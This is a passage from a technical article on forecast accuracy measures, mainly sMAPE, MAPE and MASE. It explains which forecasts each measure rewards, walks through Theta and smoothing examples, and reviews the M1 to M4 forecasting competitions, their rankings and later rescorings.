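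Gneiting's results explain why sMAPE favours something other than the median for some beliefs about the outcome. Under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the median only if it measures the distance between forecast and actual along some fixed scale, which may be stretched in places. Distances along a scale add up, so on a logarithmic scale, for example, the distance from 50 to 100 plus the distance from 100 to 200 equals the distance from 50 to 200. sMAPE isn't such a distance, because it gives 66.7% for each of the two shorter steps, which sum to 133.3%, but only 120% from 50 to 200.

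An example with two equally likely outcomes doesn't clearly show whether sMAPE rewards the median, because every forecast from $50 million to $200 million is a median and has an expected absolute error of $75 million. Suppose there is also a 4% chance of approval for a small group of patients, which would bring revenue of $100 million, and a 48% chance each of $50 million and $200 million. The median is now $100 million, which has the lowest expected absolute error. Its expected sMAPE is 64%, compared with 60.3% for a forecast of either $50 million or $200 million.

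The optimal forecast under sMAPE can also jump after a small change in probability. In the original example, an analyst who puts the chance of approval at 49% should forecast 50, and one who puts it at 51% should forecast 200. Under absolute error the optimal forecast is the median, which makes the same jump, but under squared error the forecast would only move from 123.5 to 126.5. Other scores can also have two locally optimal forecasts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) gives examples from a different family of scores, where the weighting inside the score determines which forecast is better overall.

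Real analysts would not be certain of revenue in either case. If each of the two outcomes is instead the centre of a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.2, the best forecasts move inwards to about 63 and 159, with an expected sMAPE of 64.3%. A forecast of 100 gets 66.1%, so it is still worse, but the penalty for hedging has fallen from 6.7 points to less than 2. The penalty also shrinks when the outcomes are closer together. If revenue is equally likely to be 90 or 110, forecasting either number has an expected sMAPE of 10%, and the worst forecast between them has 10.03%.

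The same effect can make a consensus score worse than its individual analysts do on average. Suppose half the analysts covering the drug company forecast 50 and the other half 200. The mean forecast is 125, which has an expected sMAPE of 65.9%, while the individual analysts average 60%. By contrast, under absolute or squared error, the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. A study that uses sMAPE to compare an AI system with a mean consensus may therefore set a slightly easier target than intended, at least for companies whose analysts disagree widely.

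### Kolassa's case against sMAPE

Kolassa's 2026 paper, subtitled "Unnecessary or Dangerous", gives the most thorough criticism of sMAPE on these grounds. It concerns intermittent demand, meaning demand for products that sell in small numbers, often with long gaps between sales. sMAPE seems suited to such data because it can score periods without sales, which MAPE can't. Besides the problem with zero actuals described in section 2, Kolassa finds two faults in the forecasts that sMAPE rewards for intermittent demand.

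If the actuals are counts, such as units sold, the optimal forecast under sMAPE is always a whole number. As in the drug company example, the expected score bulges upwards between two neighbouring possible outcomes, so its lowest point is always at one of the outcomes. A shop that sells one or two units a day with equal probability gets a better expected score for forecasting 1 or 2 than for forecasting 1.5, although it needs 1.5 to plan a month's stock.

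If sales are zero often enough, the optimal forecast under sMAPE is zero. Suppose a spare part sells no units in 48% of weeks, two units in 26% and four units in 26%. The median is 2 and the mean is 1.56. A forecast of zero scores 0% in the weeks without sales and 200% in the others, for an average of 104%. A forecast of 2 scores 200% in the weeks without sales, 0% in the weeks with two and 66.7% in the weeks with four, for an average of 113.3%. A planner who follows sMAPE would therefore never stock the part. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly observe that, on intermittent series, sMAPE in effect requires a method that predicts actual zeros.

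Neither fault is unique to sMAPE. Absolute error is minimised by the median, which for counts can always be a whole number and is zero when more than half of the weeks have no sales, so absolute error can reward zero forecasts too. Slides by the software company SAP (2016) on slow-selling products warn that tuning a method to minimise absolute error gives biased forecasts when the distribution is skewed, as it usually is for intermittent demand. sMAPE starts to favour zero forecasts before weeks without sales are a majority.

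Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it. How much of this applies to the revenue of large companies?

The objections about zeros mostly don't apply to company revenue, since a company with billions in sales won't report revenue of zero. They can apply to a biotech company with no product on the market. Suppose its revenue will be zero if regulators reject its first drug, and otherwise follows the lognormal distribution above, with a median of 100. Under sMAPE, the optimal forecast drops to zero once the chance of rejection passes about 45%. At 46%, the company's median revenue is still about 49 and its mean revenue about 61.

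Taken literally, the whole-number result is harmless for revenue, since rounding a forecast to the nearest dollar makes little difference. But the bulge that causes it matters whenever a few possible outcomes lie far apart with little probability between them, as with a drug approval or a company whose future depends on winning a single large contract or lawsuit.

For a large, stable company, sMAPE is unnecessary but does little harm. When errors are small, sMAPE, MAPE and the log ratio have nearly the same value and nearly the same optimal forecast. This may also explain why the large empirical comparison in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies, on average, in how error measures ranked forecasting methods. An average over many ordinary series can easily hide larger discrepancies for a few companies, such as drug companies.

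### What forecasters need to know before the test

Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out in 2009 that forecasters of quantities such as company profit and GDP are usually asked for a prediction without being told what would make it a good one. Some may give a mean, some a median and some the most likely value, and scorers can't tell which one they were given.

Gneiting gives two ways to fix this. The scorer can announce the measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out their own optimal forecast. Or the scorer can ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the median, and use a measure that is consistent for it.

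The second option works only approximately with sMAPE, because asking for the median gives forecasters the right incentive for most revenue forecasts but the wrong one for the drug company. It is safer to announce the list of companies and the formula, including how it treats an actual value of zero. The optimal forecast is the same whether the scale ends at 100% or 200%.

If a test uses several measures, one forecast may not be optimal for all of them. Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by root mean squared error and MAPE, among other measures. No single set of estimates can be optimal for both, so Gneiting recommends letting participants submit a different forecast for each measure. In their study of supermarket purchases, Yanchenko and colleagues forecast a full probability distribution for what each household would buy, then took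 a separate point forecast from it for each of the three measures they reported.

Studies that compare AI systems with analysts can also favor the AI system, because they can tell it about the measure but usually take the analysts' numbers from reports written for investors. For most companies, the advantage is small. If the analysts' beliefs are lognormal and they report means, it is about one point of sMAPE when the log standard deviation is 0.5 and less than a tenth of a point when it is 0.2. For the drug company, it is almost 6 points.

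Scorers can check for such effects before they score any forecasts. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, urges forecasters to simulate how an error measure behaves in a variety of situations. For company forecasts, that would mean making up probability distributions for a company's results, including some with two peaks, and checking which point forecast gets the best average score under each.

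The numbers in an analyst's table have to add up, which a simulation of single items would miss. Mean forecasts do add up, because the mean of total revenue is the sum of the means of its parts. Medians and the optimal forecasts under sMAPE generally don't. If an analyst holds the lognormal beliefs above about each of two independent divisions, the forecasts with the best expected sMAPE are 100 for each division and a little over 210 for the whole company, so a table of them wouldn't add up. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* describes MAPE as "inherently nonsensical" for forecasts of parts and totals, and extends the doubt to mean absolute error.

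## What did the M-competitions test, and what did they find?

Calculations like those above show which forecast scores best on a measure, but not which methods forecast real data well. The M-competitions tried to find that out by experiment. The organisers collected series of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as a company's yearly sales. They held back the last few values of each series and gave entrants the rest. The entrants forecast the missing values, and the organisers scored each forecast against the actual value and averaged the scores over all series and horizons.

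Entrants in M1, M3 and M4 had little information beyond the past values of each series, so those contests tested how well a rule can extrapolate a series from them.

### M1 and M2

In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman recalls how controversial such contests were at first. The controversy began with a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Hibon tried many methods on 111 series. Statisticians at the time favoured Box-Jenkins, in which an expert examines each series and fits an ARIMA model, a formula that predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. Naive 2, which needs no expert, is the no-change forecast adjusted for seasonal patterns, so for yearly data it is identical to the no-change forecast. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that in the 1979 study, Naive 2 had a MAPE 1.4% better than Box-Jenkins, while simple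 exponential smoothing (explained below) was 2.61% better.

Many statisticians objected to this. One weakness of the study was that a single person had run all the methods. In M1, reported in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), specialists ran their own methods, and the number of series rose to 1,001. The data came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics. Nine of the 24 methods were variations on the other 15. Entrants forecast six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly series. M3 and M4 kept those horizons.

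Box-Jenkins took more than an hour of work per series, so the organisers let three methods, including Box-Jenkins, run on a sample of 111 series (every ninth one). They reported five accuracy measures because they thought the best measure depended on the user. These were MAPE, the mean squared error, the average rank, the median percentage error and the share of cases in which one method beat another. They left out a few series on which a method's MAPE exceeded 1,000%, so the results exclude those methods' worst errors.

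*M1 competition*, a University of Nicosia web page by the organisers, summarises the competition's conclusions. Complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Combinations of methods were more accurate, on average, than the individual methods combined. The ranking of methods changed with the accuracy measure and the forecast horizon.

With M2, published in 1993, the organisers responded to the complaint that real forecasters know more than a series' past values. It had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six about the wider economy. Five forecasters predicted the next 15 months in real time, before the actual figures existed. They could use their own judgement and question the companies. A year later they received the new data and forecast again. The companies disguised their figures by multiplying them by a constant, which leaves percentage errors unchanged.

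The extra information in M2 made little or no difference to accuracy. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple models beat ARIMA models in M2, as they had in M1 and in the 1979 study. M2 had only 29 series and five forecasters, so it could have missed a modest benefit from inside knowledge. Still, M2 resembles an analyst's job more closely than the other M-competitions do.

### Smoothing, combination and Theta

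The simple methods that did so well take only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the company in section 1, whose last reported revenue was 835, had revenue of 655, 690, 740 and 780 in the four years before. (M3 required at least 14 values for a yearly series, but five are easier to follow.)

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and updates it each year:

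new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the value that would have best forecast the past data. With α at 0.8, an old level of 770 and a latest value of 835, the new level is 0.8 × 835 + 0.2 × 770 = 822, which is the forecast for every future year. An α of 1 gives the no-change forecast, and an α close to 0 gives a forecast close to a long-run average.

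Simple smoothing leaves out growth. Holt's method adds a smoothed estimate of the yearly change. With a level of 822 and growth of 45 a year, it forecasts 867, then 912, and so on. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, explain that Holt's method tends to forecast too high at long horizons, which is why Gardner and McKenzie introduced damped smoothing. Damped smoothing shrinks the growth each year until the forecast levels off. With a damping factor of 0.8, the forecast rises by 36 in the first year, 29 in the second and 23 in the third.

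Comb, the benchmark that most M4 entrants failed to beat, is the plain average of these three forecasts. Averaging helps because methods often miss in different directions. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 90 and 120 have sMAPE scores of 10.5% and 18.2%. Their average, 105, scores 4.9%. When both methods miss on the same side, the average falls between them, so it can't be the worst of the lot. (Section 3 showed that sMAPE can punish averaging if the forecasts lie very far apart.)

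The Theta method, which won M3, splits the series into two lines and forecasts each separately. Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015), in *The Optimised Theta Method*, set out the steps:

1. Test the series for a seasonal pattern and remove any that is found.
2. Fit a straight trend line. For the company this gives 650, 695, 740, 785 and 830, which is growth of 45 a year.
3. Make a second line by doubling each value's distance from the trend. The last value, 835, is 5 above the trend, so it becomes 840.
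4. Extend the straight line into the future, and forecast the second line with simple exponential smoothing.
5. Average the two forecasts and put the seasonal pattern back.

With α at 0.8, smoothing the second line gives 825 for every future year. The straight line gives 875 next year and 45 more each year after. The Theta forecast is the average of the two, so it is 850 next year and rises by 22.5 a year, half the past trend. Hyndman and Billah pointed out in 2003 that Theta amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift.

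Comb's forecasts are close to Theta's. If all three smoothing methods use a level of 822 and growth of 45, Comb forecasts 849 for next year and 956 for the sixth year, compared with 850 and 962.5 for Theta. Both methods forecast continued growth, but slower than in the past.

### What one series adds to the average

Suppose revenue over the next six years turns out to be 880, 910, 890, 930, 980 and 1,010. Each year gives one sMAPE term for each method:

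| Years ahead | Actual | No-change forecast | sMAPE term | Theta forecast | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 835 | 5.2% | 850 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 910 | 835 | 8.6% | 872.5 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 890 | 835 | 6.4% | 895 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 930 | 835 | 10.8% | 917.5 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 980 | 835 | 16.0% | 940 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 1,010 | 835 | 19.0% | 962.5 | 4.8% |
| Average | | | 11.0% | | 3.1% |

A single score for a yearly series combines errors from forecasts one to six years ahead, and the longer-range forecasts tend to contribute most of the error.

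The contests use these terms differently in their overall scores. The table shows the number of series of each kind; the M3 counts come from the International Institute of Forecasters and the M4 counts from Agathangelou and colleagues.

| Type of series | Periods to forecast | Series in M3 | Series in M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 645 | 23,000 |
| Quarterly | 8 | 756 | 24,000 |
| Monthly | 18 | 1,428 | 48,000 |
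| Other | 8 in M3, 13 to 48 in M4 | 174 | 5,000 |

M3's overall sMAPE averages all 37,014 forecasts, so a monthly series counts three times as much as a yearly one because it has three times as many forecasts. Yearly series make up 21% of the series but account for only 10% of the forecasts. M4 averaged within each series first, so every series counted equally.

The averaging method affects the score. When Fioruci and colleagues reran Theta on M3, its sMAPE was 13.09%, but averaging their figures by series gives 12.8%. This difference may partly explain why Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores.

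### M3: a simple method wins

Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, compared 24 methods, including several commercial forecasting programs, on 3,003 series. sMAPE now headed the list of five measures, according to University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The overall results for some of the main methods were:

| Method | sMAPE in M3 |
|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 15.47% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 14.32% |
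| Box-Jenkins (automatic) | 14.01% |
| Comb | 13.52% |
| ForecastPro (commercial software) | 13.19% |
| Theta | 13.01% |

Theta beat Naive 2 by about two and a half points and Comb by half a point. The organisers concluded that M3 agreed with the earlier contests.

Fioruci and colleagues' rerun shows how the results differed by type of series. Their figures differ slightly from the published ones because they used different software and settings.

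| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 17.88% | 11.32% | 18.18% | 6.30% | 16.58% |
| Simple smoothing | 17.77% | 10.90% | 16.23% | 6.28% | 15.15% |
| Holt (with seasons where needed) | 19.55% | 11.29% | 15.97% | 4.59% | 15.15% |
| Damped smoothing | 17.15% | 10.33% | 14.22% | 4.26% | 13.52% |
| ARIMA (automatic) | 17.58% | 9.98% | 15.35% | 4.54% | 14.30% |
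| Theta | 16.73% | 9.30% | 13.88% | 4.92% | 13.09% |

Theta's sMAPE was more than four points lower than the no-change forecast's on monthly series, but only 1.15 points lower on yearly series. Holt's method, which extends the past trend in full, did worse than the no-change forecast on yearly series. A monthly series often has a seasonal pattern that a method can learn, while a yearly series has little to learn from beyond its trend. The type of series also affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. Theta's sMAPE was 16.73% on yearly series and 4.92% on the "other" group, a far wider gap than any between two methods on the same data.

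The original Theta method placed its second line twice as far from the trend as the data. Fioruci and colleagues instead chose the multiple for each series by testing several on the last part of its known history. The best setting lowered the overall sMAPE from 13.09% to 12.85%. An entry by Fioruci and Louzada later came fifth in M4.

### M4: complexity pays at last

M4 took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series. The organisers drew them at random from a database of 900,000, mostly economic, financial, demographic and industrial data. *The M4 Competition* (2020), the organisers' full account, covers 61 methods, including their own benchmarks. Entrants could also submit prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual value with a given probability.

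The organisers no longer ranked entrants on sMAPE alone, but on an overall weighted average (OWA) that combined it with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). MASE divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a no-change forecast on the series' own past, or, for seasonal data, a forecast that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. To get the OWA, the organisers divided each entrant's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2 and averaged the two ratios. Naive 2 therefore has an OWA of 1, and lower is better.

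| Method | sMAPE in M4 | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 13.56% | 1.000 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 13.09% | 0.975 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 12.89% | 0.915 |
| Comb | 12.56% | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.31% | 0.897 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 11.99% | 0.861 |
| Runner-up (Montero-Manso and colleagues) | 11.72% | 0.838 |
| Winner (Smyl) | 11.37% | 0.821 |

According to Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, the organisers had predicted that complex methods would again fail to beat simple ones. They were wrong about the winning method, in which Slawek Smyl of Uber combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Each series has its own smoothing equations, which estimate its level and seasonal pattern. The program divides these out to put series of different sizes on a similar scale, and a neural network trained on many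 series forecasts what remains. The program then multiplies the level and seasonal pattern back in to get the final forecast. It trains the smoothing weights and the network together.

The runner-up, by Pablo Montero-Manso, Thiyanga Talagala, George Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, combined forecasts from several standard methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta. It used a machine-learning model to set the weights for each series. Both leading entries learned from many series at once, whereas classical methods fit each series separately.

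The six entries that used only machine learning did badly, finishing 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th of 60, according to *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019). All six did worse than Comb, an average of three old smoothing formulas, and only one beat Naive 2. Only sixteen methods beat Comb, and more than two-thirds of the field did worse. By sMAPE alone, the entry that finished fourth would have come second.

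Makridakis and Petropoulos call M4 the "forecasting spring", but their figures overstate the improvement from M3 to M4. They say that Theta beat Naive 2 by 2.46% in M3 and that Smyl's hybrid beat it by 19.3% in M4. The 2.46% is a difference in percentage points, while the 19.3% is the difference as a share of Smyl's score. As a share of Naive 2's score, Theta's lead was 15.9% in M3 and Smyl's was 16.1% in M4.

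There may still have been progress, because the M4 series were different. Theta beat Naive 2 by only 9.3% on them, which suggests that they left simple methods less room for improvement. The winner's lead over Comb also suggests progress, since it grew from 3.8% in M3 to 9.4% in M4.

The gain took much more computing time. SAS, a software company, reported in its summary of M4 that the no-change forecast took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series, the winner six days and the runner-up 32 days. One participant told Makridakis and Petropoulos about a huge electricity bill from running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months. *Fast ES-RNN* (2019), a version of Smyl's winning method for graphics chips, later ran 322 times faster on the quarterly series and 113 times faster on the monthly ones.

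Agathangelou and colleagues reran the ten best M4 methods and examined the four series in each category on which the ten did worst. Except on the hourly series, the ten methods' error curves were almost identical for most of these. When a series changed in a way that could not be predicted from its past values, such as a sudden jump, the choice among good methods hardly mattered.

Some practitioners objected that M4 did not resemble business forecasting. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, their main complaints were that M4 had few weekly, daily and hourly series and gave entrants no outside information, such as prices or promotions. The organisers accepted both points. M5 moved on to daily store sales and M6 to financial markets, and both used different measures from M4. M4 also excluded series with gaps or frequent zeros. For forecasting company accounts, the lack of outside information is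 the bigger problem, because a revenue forecast usually depends on facts that past revenue figures don't include, such as a new contract or a recent acquisition.

### What has happened to the M4 record

Within a year, pure machine learning had improved on its poor showing with N-BEATS, a neural network that Oreshkin and colleagues built without any smoothing formula. It has many blocks in a row, each of which makes a partial forecast and reconstructs the part of the past it has accounted for. The next block works on what is left, and the final forecast is the sum of these partial forecasts. The best version had an M4 sMAPE of 11.14% and an OWA of 0.795, about 3% lower than Smyl's. On M3 it had an sMAPE of 12.37%, against 13.01% for Theta.

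The M4 result therefore showed that six particular machine-learning entries were weak, not that neural networks need help from classical statistics. N-BEATS still relied on combination, since its forecast is the median of forecasts from 180 networks that differ in how much history they use, their random starting points and the error measure used to train them (sMAPE was one of three). It also had an advantage over the 2018 entrants, because the actuals were public when it was developed and anyone could test a new idea against them.

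Later work suggests the winners' lead was smaller than it looked. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats each method's improvement on Naive 2 like an investment return, measuring its reliability as well as its size. On M4's 48,000 monthly series, Smyl's hybrid was the most robust method by MASE. But even the best methods rarely forecast a series much better than every other entry.

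The newest forecasting methods to be compared with the M-competition entries are foundation models, large neural networks that train on huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Google released one of them, TimesFM-3, in August 2026. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ran it on 1,000 of M4's monthly series. It was about as accurate as the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018 and less accurate than the top four.

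Even that may overstate a foundation model's accuracy. Ebrahim and colleagues cite research that found only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to test 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. To avoid this overlap, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. For forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for each type of series and length of history. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. Their largest failures came when they had only two seasonal cycles to learn from.

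When the data came from a seasonal ARIMA process and covered four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. At longer horizons, TimesFM-3 also lost its advantage in avoiding large failures. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, the foundation models in the test predicted a decline for series that had levelled off, and automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error on the other types of series. On 101 real economic series newer than the models' documented training data, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

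## Did the choice of sMAPE decide who won, and why was it given up?

Theta won M3 on sMAPE, the first measure on the organisers' list. The forecasts and actuals are public, so it is easy to check whether a different method would have won on another measure.

### Scoring M3 again

Hyndman rescored seven M3 entries with sMAPE, MAPE and MASE. Six came from commercial software: ForecastPro, ForecastX, three versions of Autobox, and the automatic Box-Jenkins entry, which ForecastPro produced using only ARIMA models.

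| Method | Recalculated sMAPE | Published sMAPE | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76% | 13.01% | 1.39 | 17.42% |
| ForecastPro | 13.06% | 13.19% | 1.47 | 18.00% |
| ForecastX | 13.09% | 13.49% | 1.42 | 17.35% |
| Box-Jenkins (automatic) | 13.72% | 14.01% | 1.54 | 19.13% |
| Autobox 2 | 13.82% | 14.41% | 1.51 | 18.23% |
| Autobox 1 | 15.20% | 15.23% | 1.69 | 20.36% |
| Autobox 3 | 15.46% | 15.33% | 1.57 | 19.31% |

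Both sMAPE columns put the seven methods in the same order. MASE keeps Theta first but swaps three neighbouring pairs, putting ForecastX ahead of ForecastPro, Autobox 2 ahead of Box-Jenkins, and Autobox 3 ahead of Autobox 1. MAPE makes the same swaps and also puts ForecastX ahead of Theta by 0.07 points. So if the organisers had ranked by MAPE, Theta would have lost to a commercial program, though by a margin too small to mean much.

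ForecastPro has a lower sMAPE than ForecastX but a higher MAPE, probably because more of its large misses were too high. MAPE penalizes large over-forecasts much more than sMAPE does.

The recalculated sMAPE is usually a little lower than the published one. The gap ranges from 0.03 points for Autobox 1 to 0.59 for Autobox 2, but for Autobox 3 the recalculated value is higher. The two ways of averaging described in section 4 could explain why the gaps differ in size and sign.

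### Were the differences more than chance?

The M3 organisers reported averages without testing whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. Koning, Franses and colleagues, including the M3 co-organiser Hibon, ran those tests in *The M3 Competition: Statistical Tests of the Results* (2005). They compared each method with the best one and with the average of all methods, adjusting for the number of comparisons. Some methods were significantly better than others, but complexity still had no relation to accuracy. The accuracy measures agreed significantly with one another.

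Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, warned that readers might conclude that the choice of measure makes little difference. His earlier work with Collopy had found that it makes a large difference, especially when there are few series.

The seven methods in the table show how both can be right. On the scale from section 1, where 1 means an identical order, the sMAPE ranking agrees with the MASE ranking at 0.89 and with the MAPE ranking at 0.82. Seven methods ranked at random would rarely agree so closely, yet a different method wins under MAPE. Significant agreement between measures means that good methods tend to do well on all of them, but the winner can still differ when the leaders are close.

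Koning and colleagues also concluded that M3 had not proven the advantage of combining forecasts. Armstrong replied that they had tested whether the combination beat its best component, which was a harder claim than M3's, and that a forecaster seldom knows beforehand which component will be best. The comparison in M3 was with the typical component, and the combination's error was 4.7% lower. In 30 earlier comparisons that Armstrong collected, the combination's error was on average 12.5% lower than the typical component's. Four of these concerned company earnings, with reductions of 6.4% to 13.6%.

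Hyndman's rescoring includes a small check with newer software. The average of an automatic exponential smoothing forecast and an automatic ARIMA forecast scored 12.77% on sMAPE, 17.68% on MAPE and 1.40 on MASE. It beat both of its components on all three measures, though it beat exponential smoothing by only 0.01 percentage points on MAPE.

### The case for scaled errors

The strongest objection to sMAPE was that it could break down on ordinary data, which had little to do with who won M3. Hyndman and Koehler recommended against every measure used in M1 and M3 for this reason. They applied four simple forecasting methods to three real series: one from M3, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. The Disney and lubricant series contained zeros, and the Disney series also had negative values. The M3 series had consecutive equal values, which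 leave measures that divide by the no-change forecast's error undefined. MASE was the only measure they tried that gave a usable number in every case.

They also rejected two other measures from the competitions, the average rank and the share of series on which a method beats a benchmark. Neither measures the size of the errors, and a method's rank depends on how many other methods are in the competition.

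As section 4 explained, MASE takes its yardstick from the series' own past. For data without seasons, the formula is:

MASE = average |forecast − actual| / average |change from one period to the next in the known history|

The company in section 4 had revenue of 655, 690, 740, 780 and 835 in its five known years. The yearly changes were 35, 50, 40 and 55, an average of 45. Theta's forecasts for the next six years missed by 28.75 on average, so its MASE is 28.75 / 45, or 0.64. The no-change forecast missed by 98.3 on average, for a MASE of 2.19.

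MASE divides a method's average error by the no-change forecast's average error one year ahead in the past. The test runs up to six years ahead, where errors are larger, so even the no-change forecast doesn't score exactly 1. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't show that a method did worse than the no-change forecast over the same years.

MASE divides the absolute error by a constant set before anyone forecasts, which avoids several of the faults described in sections 2 and 3. Forecasts of 110 and 90 get the same score when the actual is 100, and zero or negative actuals cause no trouble. Because the divisor is constant, the optimal forecast for any one series is the median of the forecaster's predictive distribution, whatever its shape.

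Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds a statistical argument. The standard test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate takes the difference between their errors in each period and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. The test works only if those differences have a well-behaved average and spread, and Franses finds that they do under MASE but not under various other measures.

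MASE can become misleadingly large when a company's past values were nearly flat, just as MAPE can when the actual value is near zero. Suppose a company's revenue has alternated between 500 and 501 for years, and then a forecast misses by 50. The percentage error is about 10%, but the MASE is 50. If the other 99 companies in a group of 100 each have a MASE of 1, this one company raises the average to 1.49.

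Dividing the error by the average level of the series would be a simpler way to scale it. In the example, that average is 740 and Theta's average error is 3.9% of it, which is as easy to read as a MAPE. But according to R-bloggers, such a score can change dramatically as new data arrive if the series has a trend, as a growing company's revenue does.

### M4's compromise

By the time of M4, the organisers had the case for MASE in front of them. They adopted it without dropping sMAPE. Each entry's rank depended on its OWA, which as a formula is:

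OWA = ½ × (sMAPE of the method / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE of the method / MASE of Naive 2)

Smyl's winning entry had an sMAPE of 11.37% against 13.56% for Naive 2, a ratio of 0.839. Its MASE was 1.536 against 1.912, a ratio of 0.803. The average of the two ratios is 0.821.

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) explain in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* that the organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all 100,000 series before dividing by Naive 2's averages. Dividing series by series would have produced enormous ratios wherever Naive 2 was almost exactly right.

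The organisers kept sMAPE because percentage errors are easy to understand and don't depend on the size of the series. A reader can roughly interpret Theta's sMAPE of 3.1% for the company above, but needs to know that revenue used to change by 45 a year to interpret a MASE of 0.64. The organisers reported a correlation of about 0.90 between the two measures, but averaged them instead of choosing one because they could still rank methods differently.

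According to the University of Nicosia's results page, *M4 competition*, the full rankings also list sMAPE and MASE separately, so readers can see what combining them changed. Smyl came first on both. The entry described in *A combination-based forecasting method for the M4-competition* (2019) was second on sMAPE but lost that place in the combined ranking because its MASE was weaker.

### The average mattered as much as the measure

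An entry's overall sMAPE is the mean of its scores on 100,000 series. Egrioglu and Fildes plotted these scores and found them heavily skewed, with many small errors and a long tail of large ones. The winner's mean sMAPE was 11.37%, but its median was 6.27%. They rescored the ten best entries using medians instead of means, and counted how often each entry had the lowest sMAPE of the ten on a series.

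| Entry | Official rank | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians | Series on which it was best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | 6.265% | 0.933 | 0.8048 | 18.5% |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 2 | 6.259% | 0.932 | 0.8037 | 11.0% |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | 6.361% | 0.927 | 0.8082 | 8.7% |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 4 | 6.356% | 0.940 | 0.8136 | 7.4% |
| Pedregal and colleagues | 10 | 6.536% | 0.983 | 0.8438 | 14.2% |

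If medians replace means, the runner-up wins on both sMAPE and OWA, and the third-placed entry wins on MASE. The margins are tiny, so the top entries are practically tied on the typical series. Smyl's lead came largely from the difficult series. Smyl's lead over Comb falls from 9.4% on mean sMAPE to 5.5% on median sMAPE.

Egrioglu and Fildes conclude that the median should replace the mean. That goes too far for users who care about large errors, such as a bank with money in every company on a list, because the median hardly reflects how bad the worst half of the forecasts were.

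The last column shows why these rankings are a poor guide to choosing a method for a single series. At least one of the other nine methods beat Smyl's on more than four in five series, and the tenth-placed entry was best on more series than the runner-up was. Egrioglu and Fildes also checked how often each entry got the direction of change right. Smyl's method led there too, with 55.8%, and the entry ranked ninth by OWA came second.

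*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* finds a similar pattern in its re-analysis of M4's monthly series. On MASE, Smyl's entry has the best average improvement on Naive 2, 11.6%, and the best ratio of that average to its spread across series. On OWA, the third-placed entry has the best average improvement, 18.7% against Smyl's 15.7%, and a better ratio than Smyl's. Smyl's entry did better on MASE, so the other entry's lead on OWA presumably comes from sMAPE, the other half of OWA. Here sMAPE does seem to decide the winner, but overall the rankings by average improvement and by ratio are much alike.

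Defenders of sMAPE can fairly say that none of this makes a bad method rank as a good one. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) note in *ModelRadar* that forecasters don't agree on the best measure, but that with a large enough sample the same method comes out best on most measures. They use sMAPE to compare 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, most of them from M1, M3 and M4.

Their results also show how much the ranking can change when the measure stays the same. A neural network called NHITS had the lowest sMAPE overall, but automatic exponential smoothing and Theta did better one step ahead. On the tenth of the series that were hardest for a seasonal no-change forecast, plain exponential smoothing had the best average. When Cerqueira and colleagues counted differences of less than 10% as ties, NHITS tied with its rivals on a substantial share of the series. For choosing a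 method to forecast company revenue one year ahead, the series and horizons in a ranking therefore matter at least as much as whether it used sMAPE or MASE.

### M5: too many zeros

M5 dropped sMAPE altogether. According to *M5 accuracy competition* (2020), the organisers' report, entrants had to forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. The series overlap because some follow one product in one store, while others add up sales across products, stores or states, up to the total.

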